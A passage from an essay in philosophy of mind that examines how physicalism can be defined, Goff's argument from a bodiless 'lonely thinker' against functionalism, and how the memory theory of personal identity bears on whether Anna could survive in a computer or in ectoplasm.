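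There is a more serious problem with the definition. Consider a world exactly like ours except that it also contains a wisp of pure experience that never affects anything. It is a physical duplicate of our world, but it is not a duplicate in every way. So if physicalism is true of our world, the definition implies that no such world is possible. Yet it seems wrong that we could prove ghosts impossible just by showing that there are none here. Philosophers have proposed several repairs:

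- Frank Jackson considers only *minimal* physical duplicates. To make one, copy everything physical about our world and then stop. Physicalism is true if any such copy is a copy of everything.
- Lewis sets aside worlds that contain *alien* properties, meaning fundamental properties that nothing in our world has. Among the remaining worlds, no two differ unless they differ physically. In *Reduction of Mind* he calls this the common core of all materialist theories.
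- Chalmers requires that any physical duplicate of our world preserve all its *positive* facts, such as the fact that Anna has a headache. It may contain extra things, but it may not leave any of these facts out.

Under all three definitions, a physicalist can say that Anna could survive in ectoplasm. A world where she survives this way contains something added to the physical, so it is not a minimal physical duplicate of ours. Ectoplasm would also have alien properties. Chalmers's definition permits adding ectoplasm as long as nothing positive is missing.

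### Ghosts in a physically identical world

Francescotti thinks that these repairs allow too much. He agrees that physicalism is contingent and that there could have been ghosts, but he argues that any world with ghosts must differ physically from ours. His main reason is that the absence of disembodied minds is a fact about minds. If there could have been countless ghosts without any physical difference, the physical facts do not determine that there are none, so something about the mental does not depend on the physical. He adds that if the physical facts did not exclude ghosts, no amount of physical knowledge could make us confident that a crowd of them was not about to appear.

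Hawthorne, in *Blocking Definitions of Materialism*, takes the opposite view, that a materialist should allow for a world with the same physical character as ours and some immaterial minds as well. This seems more natural. A list of party guests does not rule out others unless someone adds "and that was all". Jackson's instruction to copy the physical things and then stop adds the same condition. The physicalist claims that our world contains only physical things, and she need not claim that their presence rules out immaterial ones. A sudden crowd of ghosts can be possible without being at all likely. The physical facts up to today do not strictly rule out a change in the law of gravity tomorrow, but we are right not to expect one.

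Even if Francescotti is right, the physicalist loses little. He would have to say that Anna's dying brain could not produce a mind in ectoplasm that never affects anything physical, in a world that otherwise matches ours. But he could accept a world where her ghost moves the curtains, because that world differs physically from ours. He needs only one possible world in which Anna survives without being physical, whether or not she affects anything physical there.

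### Blockers

Hawthorne was more interested in a different immaterial addition, called a *blocker*. Imagine a world where a certain brain state guarantees pain unless an immaterial being prevents it, which such a being could do without altering anything physical. No such beings happen to exist in this world, so everyone in that brain state is in pain. A minimal physical duplicate of this world has no blockers either, so it matches the original in every way. Jackson's definition therefore implies that physicalism is true in the original world. But this seems wrong, because the physical facts guarantee pain only if there are no blockers.

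The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three responses. Some physicalists might accept that physicalism is true of this world after all. Others might define physicalism by something weaker than supervenience, as Stephan Leuenberger does. Others might adopt Chalmers's definition. Pain is a positive fact, and a physical duplicate that contained a blocker would lack pain, so physicalism is false of this world by his definition. Francescotti's unrestricted definition has the same result. The encyclopedia treats the matter as unsettled, but *Physicalism UnBlocked* (2020) argues that the problem of blockers is just a needlessly elaborate version of a familiar objection to defining physicalism by supervenience.

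Functionalists have their own reason not to worry about blockers. If being in pain is just having a state that fills the pain role, a blocker could not remove Anna's headache while leaving all the causes and effects of her brain state in place. It would have to stop that state from filling the role, and then she would no longer reach for the aspirin, which is a physical difference. So blockers seem to threaten only physicalists who think there is more to pain than its role.

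### Which physicalist theses fall

"Physicalism" covers several theses, and granting that Anna could survive without her body affects them differently. In the table, the first thesis is about people, the second is about types of mental state, such as pain in general, and the third is about particular events, such as Anna's headache on Monday. The last is a repaired form of the supervenience thesis.

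| Thesis | Anna could survive in a computer | Anna could survive in ectoplasm |
|---|---|---|
| A person is identical with her body | Falls | Falls |
| Each type of mental state is a type of brain state | Falls, unless limited to particular kinds of creature | Falls, unless limited to particular kinds of creature |
| Each actual mental event is a physical event | Stands | Stands, unless the very same event could have been non-physical |
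| Mental facts supervene on physical facts | Stands | Stands |

Functionalism refutes the second thesis without the memory theory. Even if the person in the computer is not Anna, the thesis is false if some computer could have a headache of the same type as hers. This is the usual argument from multiple realisation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* examines along with several replies. One reply is that headaches are a more general physical type that brains and suitable computers share. This might work for the computer, but not for ectoplasm, which has no physical properties. Lewis's theory, which makes pain relative to a population, accommodates both cases, but only by giving up the claim that pain is always the same physical state.

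The third thesis is about events that actually happen, so it is unaffected by the possibility of a headache occurring in ectoplasm in some other world. It is threatened only if the particular headache Anna had on Monday could have been non-physical. In that case, by the necessity of identity, the headache was not identical with a physical event, and the physicalist has to say, with Boyd, that physical events constitute it. Even the computer case raises this problem for states that last. Anna believes on Monday that Paris is in France, and she still believes it on Wednesday. If that is one belief, it was not identical with a state of the brain that burned. The physicalist can answer that there were two beliefs, the second a copy of the first, or she can again say that physical states constitute the belief rather than being identical with it.

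The last two theses are independent of each other. In *Mental and Physical Events*, McGinn compares mental and physical types to civilian jobs and military ranks. The same man can be a tailor and a colonel, but being a tailor doesn't make him a colonel. Likewise, every mental event could be a physical event even if its physical type did not determine its mental type. Two people could then be physically alike and have quite different mental lives.

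Neither thesis is clearly enough for physicalism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Token-Identity and Minimal Materialism* explains, Donald Davidson counted an event as physical if it has a physical description. Critics object that an event could have such a description even if part of it was an immaterial mind's thinking. Supervenience is compatible with a dualism in which mind and matter are distinct but necessarily connected.

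This is one reason to define physicalism by realisation instead. In the version that *Pereboom’s Robust Non-reductive Physicalism* defends, a brain state realises Anna's headache if four conditions hold:

1. Having a headache just is having some state or other that meets a certain condition, such as filling a role.
2. Given the physical laws, brain states of this type fill that role in certain physical circumstances.
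3. Those laws and circumstances actually hold.
4. The headache whose occurrence follows from the first three conditions is this very one.

Under this definition, we could in principle derive the occurrence of the headache from the physical laws, the physical circumstances and an account of what a headache is. The connection between the headache and the brain state is therefore more than a brute fact, even though the definition does not identify the two, or identify headaches in general with any type of brain state. The definition also allows ectoplasm to fill the same role in another world. Physicalism of this kind is compatible with Anna's surviving in a computer or in ectoplasm.

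### Blocking an argument for dualism

Someone could accept all of this and still be a dualist. Even if Anna's ability to outlast her body does not show that she has a soul, she may have one. A physicalist who allows that ectoplasm could take over from Anna's brain can no longer make the usual objections that a non-physical mind is incoherent or that matter could never affect one. The physicalist instead needs evidence that no such minds actually exist. Functionalism does not provide this evidence because it is neutral on the question, though in practice it has attracted few dualists. Lycan (2009), in *Giving Dualism its Due*, had heard of only one dualist functionalist, Roland Puccetti.

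Lycan had been a materialist for forty years when he wrote this paper, and he did not intend to change his mind. He thinks the arguments for dualism fail, but has come to think the arguments for materialism fail too. Lewis and Armstrong, for example, took pain to be whatever state fills the pain role, and inferred that pain is C-fibre firing because C-fibre firing fills that role.

He replies that no dualist should define pain by its role, because she knows pain first by how it feels and learns its causes and effects from experience. The argument also assumes that only one state fills the role. A dualist could say that an injury causes both a brain event and an immaterial pain, and that either is enough to make the person wince. Lycan finds this double causation silly, but he knows of no evidence against it except that it is more complicated. He makes the same objection to David Papineau's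 argument that conscious events must be physical because all physical effects have sufficient physical causes.

He also considers nine objections to substance dualism and thinks a dualist can answer all of them fairly respectably. The most damaging is that nobody has a good model of how a mind outside space could move a body. But nobody has a good theory of causation in general either, and he suggests that dualists should place the mind in space, in the head behind the eyes, where it seems to be. Another objection is that brain damage affects reasoning and emotion. He answers that Descartes knew the mind depends on the brain in detail, and that no dualist has to deny it.

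This leaves simplicity as the main reason to prefer physicalism, and Lycan thinks simplicity counts only when nearly everything else is equal. Many physicalists would give it more weight. The memory theory, if true, helps them a little, because it explains how Anna lasts from one day to the next without mentioning a soul. But this will not persuade a dualist who believes in the soul for reasons other than what it explains. She thinks she is aware of her own mind from the inside, and that what she finds there is not physical.

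## The objection from a mind that nothing realises

When Anna survives in a computer or in ectoplasm, something still fills the roles that her brain filled on Monday. Descartes's doubt goes further, and Goff argues that functionalists who point to ectoplasm have not answered it.

Suppose Anna has a headache while she reads Descartes's second meditation. She follows him in supposing that she has no body or brain and that nothing else in space exists. An all-powerful demon may have created her a moment ago, with false memories of a long life, and may destroy her a moment from now. But she can't doubt that she exists, that she is thinking, or that she is in pain. If she treats everything she can doubt as false, she is left supposing that only a thinker exists, that it exists only now, and that it has no features except its present thoughts and experiences. Goff's argument is about this lonely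 thinker, whose mind nothing realises.

### Pain with nothing to fill the role

Goff first argues against the analytic form of role functionalism, which holds that "Anna is in pain" means that Anna has some further state that fills the pain role. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If this is what "pain" means, nobody can coherently suppose that a thinker is in pain but has no further state to fill the role.
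2. A reader with a headache supposes exactly this at the end of the second meditation.
3. What she supposes is coherent.
4. So this is not what "pain" means.

Appealing to ectoplasm doesn't answer the objection, because a state of ectoplasm would be a further state. Goff relies only on what a theory of a word's meaning implies about what we can coherently suppose, not on Descartes's principle that whatever we clearly conceive is possible.

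The realiser functionalism of Armstrong and Lewis is more flexible, because the state that fills the role in the relevant population could be a basic one that nothing else realises. Lewis allowed for a madman whose pain has none of the usual effects on him, as long as he has the state that fills the role in his population. But the lonely thinker has no population, and nothing in its world fills the role. Lewis once suggested that the relevant population might be that of the person using the word, but this doesn't help, because Anna is supposing that she is alone. Goff says that "pain" would then apply to nothing, just as "head of state" applies to nothing if there are no countries. That contradicts Anna's supposition that her head hurts.

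### Could pain fill its own role?

When Goff discussed his paper online in 2012, Declan Smithies and Tom McClelland asked why the role needs anything more basic to fill it. Perhaps pain itself fills the pain role, and we can only find out empirically whether anything underlies it. McClelland compared pains with electrons. Physicists identify electrons by what they do, and we can't tell from the concept of an electron whether electrons are basic or something smaller fills their role. A functionalist who thought of pain this way could accept that the lonely thinker is possible and still hold that brains realise pain in our world.

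Goff replied that this is a new theory, so his argument still refutes the standard ones. He also thinks he can conceive of a thinker whose states have no causes or effects, in which case not even pain would fill the pain role. He finds this especially plausible if causation is just regular patterns, as Hume is often taken to have held, because a single thinker that lasts only a moment leaves no room for patterns. Smithies suggested that the thinker might still have dispositions it never gets to show, such as a disposition to wince if it had a face. He also doubted that we can conceive of a pain that the thinker neither dislikes nor believes it has. Our intuitions are less reliable here than Goff's argument needs them to be. A throb without effects is fairly easy to imagine, but it is hard to say what would make a state the belief that it is Monday if it had no tendency to affect the thinker's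 other thoughts.

But a functionalist who says that pain fills its own role has explained only how pain is connected to other things, not what it consists of. Bealer (2001), in *The Self-Consciousness Argument*, distinguishes two kinds of functionalism. *Ontological* functionalism defines mental states by the interactions of more basic states that realise them. *Ideological* functionalism only identifies mental states by their interactions with one another. The ideological version allows for an unrealised pain, but Bealer points out that it gives up the materialist explanation of how mental properties are related to physical ones.

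Bealer argues that functionalists have to retreat to this version anyway, for a reason that has nothing to do with Descartes.

1. A complete psychological theory will say that someone who is in pain and attends to her own mind is aware that she is in pain.
2. Lewis's method replaces "in pain" throughout with a variable that stands for the more basic state that fills the role.
3. In human beings that state is, let us say, C-fibre firing. So the definition implies that when Anna attends to her headache she is aware that her C-fibres are firing.
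4. But Anna is aware that she is in pain, and may never have heard of C-fibres.

A functionalist could leave the words "in pain" after "aware that", but then the definition would contain a mental term it was supposed to remove. Michael Tooley objected that Bealer mishandles the logic of phrases like "aware that". Bealer answers that the functionalist is the one who needs a method for replacing the words, and that every available method either gives the wrong result or leaves a mental term undefined.

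Ted Parent suggested instead that the functional facts might determine the mental facts without the reverse being true. Having states that fill the right roles would then be enough for pain but not required for it, so a lonely thinker would not be a counterexample. Goff replied that anyone who says this still has to explain what "pain" means so that the mental facts follow from the functional ones, and he thinks any such explanation will be a causal definition of the kind he has refuted. He may be right, but Anna's case needs only the weaker claim that filling the roles is enough for a mind. The computer could then have a mind even if minds can also exist in some other way.

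### Doubting that anything realises the mind

In the same discussion, Ian Phillips raised the more basic question of whether Anna can coherently doubt that *anything* realises her thoughts, even if she can doubt that a brain does. If she can't, she would know that she had some underlying nature without knowing which. Goff answered that by the end of the meditation she has doubted everything except her conscious states, so she has also doubted that anything realises them.

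This answer is too quick. Anna might not know what realises her thoughts, not know whether anything does, or suppose that nothing does. Only the last contradicts role functionalism. Descartes does not clearly suppose this, since at this stage he leaves open whether he is a body. Goff does, by having the reader suppose that nothing exists beyond what she is certain of. But if analytic functionalism is true, she cannot coherently suppose that whatever realises her thoughts does not exist. She only seems to, like the man in Arnauld's example who denies Pythagoras's theorem.

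Goff doesn't believe anyone could overlook such a basic part of what "pain" means. Phillips replied that if this reasoning were good, it would be hard to understand how anyone could disagree about analytic functionalism. People's grasp of a concept may show in how they apply it but not in what they say about it.

*The analytic functionalists were probably right*, a post about experiments by its author and Wesley Buckwalter, reports that people are as willing to attribute happiness and anger to a disembodied ghost as to his human counterpart, provided the ghost meets the right causal conditions. So people do not seem to think that feelings require a body. But a ghost who gets angry for the usual reasons, and with the usual results, is more like a mind made of ectoplasm than like Goff's thinker, so the experiment does not show whether people would attribute anger where nothing filled the role.

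Other critics deny that anyone can conceive of a bodiless thinker. Janzen, in *Physicalists Have Nothing to Fear from Ghosts* (2012), argues that all experience is from a perspective. I see a tree from where I am, even a hallucination has a "here", and according to Janzen I can think about a logical puzzle only from my present position in space. Janzen concludes that anyone who conceives of a conscious being is already conceiving of an embodied one. O'Conaill (2021), in *Laying ghosts to rest*, replies that a person can have an experience *as if* from a point in space without being in space. This seems right. Someone asleep in Leeds may dream of watching the sea from a beach. We can't tell where she is from the viewpoint in her dream, so we can't infer from it that she has to be anywhere.

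Analytic functionalists can still say that Goff's reader is confused, but they have to explain how she could miss a contradiction in a word she has used since childhood. O'Conaill, who defends physicalism, thinks that the lonely thinker is conceivable and that it is a serious problem for any view on which the mental facts follow from the physical facts by reasoning alone.

### Pointing at pain without knowing what it is

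Empirical functionalists lose little by accepting all this, since they can say that an unrealised pain, like water without hydrogen, is conceivable but impossible. Many physicalists who are not functionalists give the same kind of answer. Goff aims a second argument at them, about how they think mental concepts work.

They often say that our concept of pain refers to a brain state because of facts we can't discover by reflection. These might be facts about what causes us to use the concept, what our brains can recognise, or what the concept evolved to do. On this account, thinking about pain is like pointing at a glass and saying "that stuff, whatever it is", except that we point inwards. Goff calls such concepts "blind pointers" because they are completely opaque.

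He thinks this can't be right. If I know that someone is suffering over the loss of her reputation and regrets having trusted the wrong person, I know a great deal about her, and I am doing more than referring to states she is in. Similarly, when Anna doubts that the physical world exists, she still has a rich conception of herself as someone who doubts, wants and feels. Kevin Ryan, a participant in the online discussion, objected that introspection is often unreliable. Goff thought this was irrelevant, and it seems that someone can misjudge whether she is angry and still understand what it is to be angry.

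The reply based on water and hydrogen works only for opaque concepts, so it fails if mental concepts are not opaque. Goff therefore thinks he can repair Descartes's argument by making it about mental properties. He keeps Descartes's principle linking clear and distinct conceiving to possibility and replaces the other two premises.

- Premise 2*: I have a clear and distinct conception of my mental properties being present where nothing neurophysiological or functional is.
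- Premise 3*: If my mental properties could be present in that way, they are different from every neurophysiological or functional property.

It follows that my mental properties are neither neurophysiological nor functional.

Premise 3* follows from the necessity of identity, so the argument depends mainly on premise 2*. For the conceiving to be clear and distinct, the concepts on both sides must be transparent, which means they reveal the whole nature of what they refer to. Functional concepts easily meet this condition, because a full description of a causal role leaves out nothing about the property of filling it. For brain states, Goff stipulates that "neurophysiological" refers to properties whose nature brain science could fully reveal, with help from more basic sciences.

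He allows that mental concepts may be only *translucent*, revealing just part of a mental state's nature. In that case, he would apply the argument to the part they reveal. If the part of pain we grasp could exist without anything neural or functional, then that part is neither neural nor functional, which would be enough to refute the usual kind of physicalism.

Goff applies the argument to thought as well as sensation, since someone at the end of the Second Meditation is aware of doubting and wanting things. Phillips questioned whether it applies to states that are not conscious episodes. For example, Anna believes that Paris is in France even when she is not thinking about it, and she would not find that belief by attending to what is currently in her mind. Jeremy Dunham pointed out that Descartes might have objected to using a headache as the example, because he thought that sensation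 was closely tied to the body and that only the intellect could exist entirely without one.

### Ghost twins and ghost counterparts

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is only that Anna's headache is not a neural or functional property, which is property dualism. It does not follow that the thing with the headache is a soul, because the argument does not rule out that Anna has a weight and a circulation as well as a non-physical headache.

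Goff, in *Ghosts and Sparse Properties* (2010), explains why the lonely thinker does not give Descartes more than this. He defines a *ghost* as a creature that is conscious, whose consciousness does not depend on any more fundamental property, and that has no other fundamental property. There are then two things that we might mean by supposing that Anna could be a ghost:

- Anna's *ghost twin* is a ghost whose experiences are exactly like hers.
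- Anna's *ghost counterpart* is Anna herself, existing as a ghost.

A world that contains only Anna's ghost twin is not a world where Anna exists without her body, just as a world with a perfect wooden copy of the Eiffel Tower is not one where the Eiffel Tower itself is wooden. Descartes needs it to be possible for Anna herself to exist without her body. Goff can't see what would justify believing this, because Anna may have features that no reflection on her experiences would reveal. Some other creature might have her experiences and nothing else, but it doesn't follow that Anna could.

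This distinction between some mind and Anna's mind also arose with ectoplasm. There the broad memory theory connected the two, because it allowed Anna to turn into something non-physical. No theory makes that connection for the ghost counterpart just because someone has conceived of a ghost twin.

### A headache that is basic in one world only

Even if ghost twins don't help prove that Anna has a soul, they may still threaten physicalism. A physicalist might hope to reply, as she does about ectoplasm, that pain has a different basis, or none, in some other world but is entirely physical in ours. Goff (2010) argues against this reply using Lewis's distinction between *sparse* properties, such as negative charge, which make things really alike, and the many less natural ones, such as being an elephant. Lewis held that there are just enough sparse properties to describe everything completely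 without repetition.

1. Suppose there could be two of Anna's ghost twins, Bill and Ben, in one world. They are really alike because they share a sparse property, their experience.
2. Anna's experience is exactly like Bill's, so she is like Bill in the same way that Ben is.
3. So Anna has that sparse property too.
4. Sparse properties are the fundamental ones. So Anna's experience is fundamental and does not consist in anything her neurons or particles do.

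Goff aimed the argument mainly at Russellian monism, which he calls "funny physicalism". On this view, physics describes what matter does but not what it is like in itself, and our experience consists in this hidden nature. This view is the natural way to avoid his later argument, because he defines neurophysiological properties as ones that science can fully reveal. Cutter also uses ghosts against Russellian monism in *Against the Middle Ground*.

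The physicalist can reject the fourth step by saying that the same property may be fundamental in the ghost's world and realised by something more basic in ours. Goff objects that it is then hard to see how properties that are real but not fundamental could cause anything that the fundamental ones had not already caused. He does not claim to have refuted the view, and Boyd and other non-reductive physicalists have already accepted this difficulty.

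However, a role functionalist can't give this reply. For her, being in pain *is* having some other state that fills a role, so pain can't be fundamental in any world. She has to say that ghost twins are impossible. A physicalist who made the concession about ectoplasm because she was a functionalist therefore has fewer replies available than a physicalist who isn't a functionalist.

### From conceiving a ghost to its possibility

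O'Conaill argues that our ability to conceive of ghosts gives us little reason to think they are possible. When we imagine a scene, we imagine how some things would look or feel and simply stipulate the rest. He asks us to imagine that Napoleon lost his last battle at a village near Waterloo with exactly the same landscape. The mental picture is the same as it would be for Waterloo, and only our stipulation makes it a picture of the other village.

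When Anna imagines the lonely thinker from the inside, she imagines feeling what she feels now. An ordinary woman with a brain could feel the same. The thinker is a ghost only because Anna stipulates that it has no brain and no other features. But we can stipulate almost anything that we are not certain is impossible. I can imagine a baby with two strangers and stipulate that the baby is me and the strangers are my biological parents, though many philosophers think I could not have had different biological parents. O'Conaill concludes that stipulation is not a reliable guide to what is possible.

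Goff proposed a principle that might exclude such mistakes. He says that when we think of experiences purely in terms of what they are like, whatever we can conceive is possible. But we can think only about an experience without thinking that it exists alone, just as a geometer can ignore a line's breadth without thinking that it has none. O'Conaill points out that when we think of a ghost, we think of an experience and add that nothing else exists. That addition is not part of what the experience is like, so Goff's principle does not cover it.

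Goff can still appeal to transparency. He thinks that if our concepts of experience and of the physical reveal the whole nature of both, nothing else could make the combination impossible. O'Conaill answers that even the whole nature of a thing may not include every condition it needs to exist. Goff himself accepts that there could be no pain unless 100 times 127 were 12,700, although nobody learns this by attending to pain. Perhaps, in the same way, there could be no pain unless something realised it, although being realised is no part of what pain is. O'Conaill gives no independent reason to believe in this requirement, but he thinks the defender of ghosts has to rule it out.

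This last reply blocks Goff's argument but does little to help a physicalist. If we know the whole nature of pain, and being realised by something physical is not part of it, then pain looks like an extra thing that physical states must accompany. A dualist who thinks mind and matter are necessarily connected could accept that. To hold that pain is nothing over and above the physical, the physicalist does better to deny that our concept of pain reveals its whole nature.

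### What concepts of experience reveal

Many physicalists deny this, using a proposal Brian Loar made in 1990. They say that experience seems so different from anything physical because our concepts of experience are special. Anna thinks about her headache by attending to it or remembering it, and a neuroscientist thinks about the same state by describing cells. If these are two independent ways of thinking about one thing, nobody could work out by reasoning alone that they are about the same thing. Balog's *The Rise and Fall of the Mind-Body Problem* defends an account of this kind.

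The physicalist does not then have to call the concept of pain a blind pointer. By attending to her headache, Anna may become acquainted with it more closely than any description would allow, and still not know what it consists of. Goff would answer that if she understands even part of its nature, he can run his argument on that part. But knowing how a headache feels may not be knowing part of its nature in the sense his argument requires. Someone may know a tune perfectly by ear without knowing which notes are in it, and it would be odd to conclude that some part of the tune does not consist of notes.

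Balog also argues that if reflection alone could show that experience is never physical, it could show that a wholly physical being with experiences is impossible. She sees no way to rule out such a being by reflection, and concludes that arguments like Goff's must have a false premise. The obvious reply is that anyone whose concept of pain is transparent can rule it out, so each side seems to the other to be assuming what it should prove. Balog thinks neither reasoning nor any likely evidence can break this deadlock. She suggests that physicalism and dualism may both be true descriptions of the same reality in different terms, though few on either side would welcome that.

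In *The Conceivability Wars*, Cortesi (2026) puts more pressure on the physicalist by defending "phenomenal essentialism", the thesis that someone who thinks of an experience by how it feels is in a position to grasp what it essentially is. As Kripke noted, anything that felt just like pain would be pain, whereas something could look just like water without being water. Cortesi argues that this thesis is a problem for physicalists who think that, on ideal reflection, a physical duplicate of Anna without any experience is inconceivable. They must explain the thesis away, reject some other assumption of the debate, or accept that mental things depend on physical ones but are distinct from them. He leaves open whether the thesis is compatible with a physicalism that allows such duplicates to be conceivable but not possible.

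Kripke's observation supports part of what Cortesi and Goff want, namely that hurting is essential to pain. It does not show that hurting is something over and above a state of the brain, just as we can't work out what a triangle on a blackboard is made of from the fact that it must have three sides. To show that hurting is more than a brain state, they also need the claim that we grasp the *whole* nature of what we feel, or at least of some part of it, and this is much harder to establish by attending to a headache.

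### A thinker that lasts a moment

The lonely thinker also raises a question about the memory theory. The demon gives it apparent memories of a childhood, but it exists only for a moment. If psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time, it may seem that this thinker could not be a person, or anybody in particular.

But the memory theory says under what conditions a person at one time is the same person as someone at another. The thinker exists at only one time, so the question mostly doesn't arise, and when it does, the theory gives a sensible answer. Suppose the thinker seems to remember Anna's tenth birthday, and Anna once existed in its world. The demon invented the memory, so it doesn't depend on anything that happened to Anna. It is therefore not even a quasi-memory, and the thinker is not Anna. On Lewis's theory of stages, the thinker would presumably be a person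 with just one very short stage, which is also compatible with the memory theory.

Shoemaker's view that a thinker must be able to last until its states have their effects is harder to reconcile with the case. But a thinker that the demon destroys early may have been *able* to last, like a match that gets wet before anyone strikes it. If Goff is right that we can also conceive of a thinker whose states could have no effects, Shoemaker must say that it would not really be thinking. That would follow from his functionalism, though, which someone could reject while still holding the memory theory.

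The theory also doesn't cover whether Anna could have *been* the lonely thinker from the start, because that question compares her with someone in another possible world, and no chain of memories connects people across worlds. So the memory theory gives neither the physicalist nor Descartes a reason to accept Anna's ghost counterpart.

The theory does cover one version of the case. Suppose the last states of Anna's burning brain produce a mind that nothing realises, and that its memories and intentions depend reliably on hers. If this mind had only a headache and a thought about what day it was, it would preserve far too few of her memories, beliefs and traits to be strongly connected to her. But if it had all of them and lasted for years, it would be Anna according to the broad memory theory, which requires a reliable cause and no branching but sets no condition on what the later mind consists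 of. A physicalist who wants to deny that Anna could survive in this way has to rely either on functionalism, which implies that there could be no such mind, or on the narrow view.
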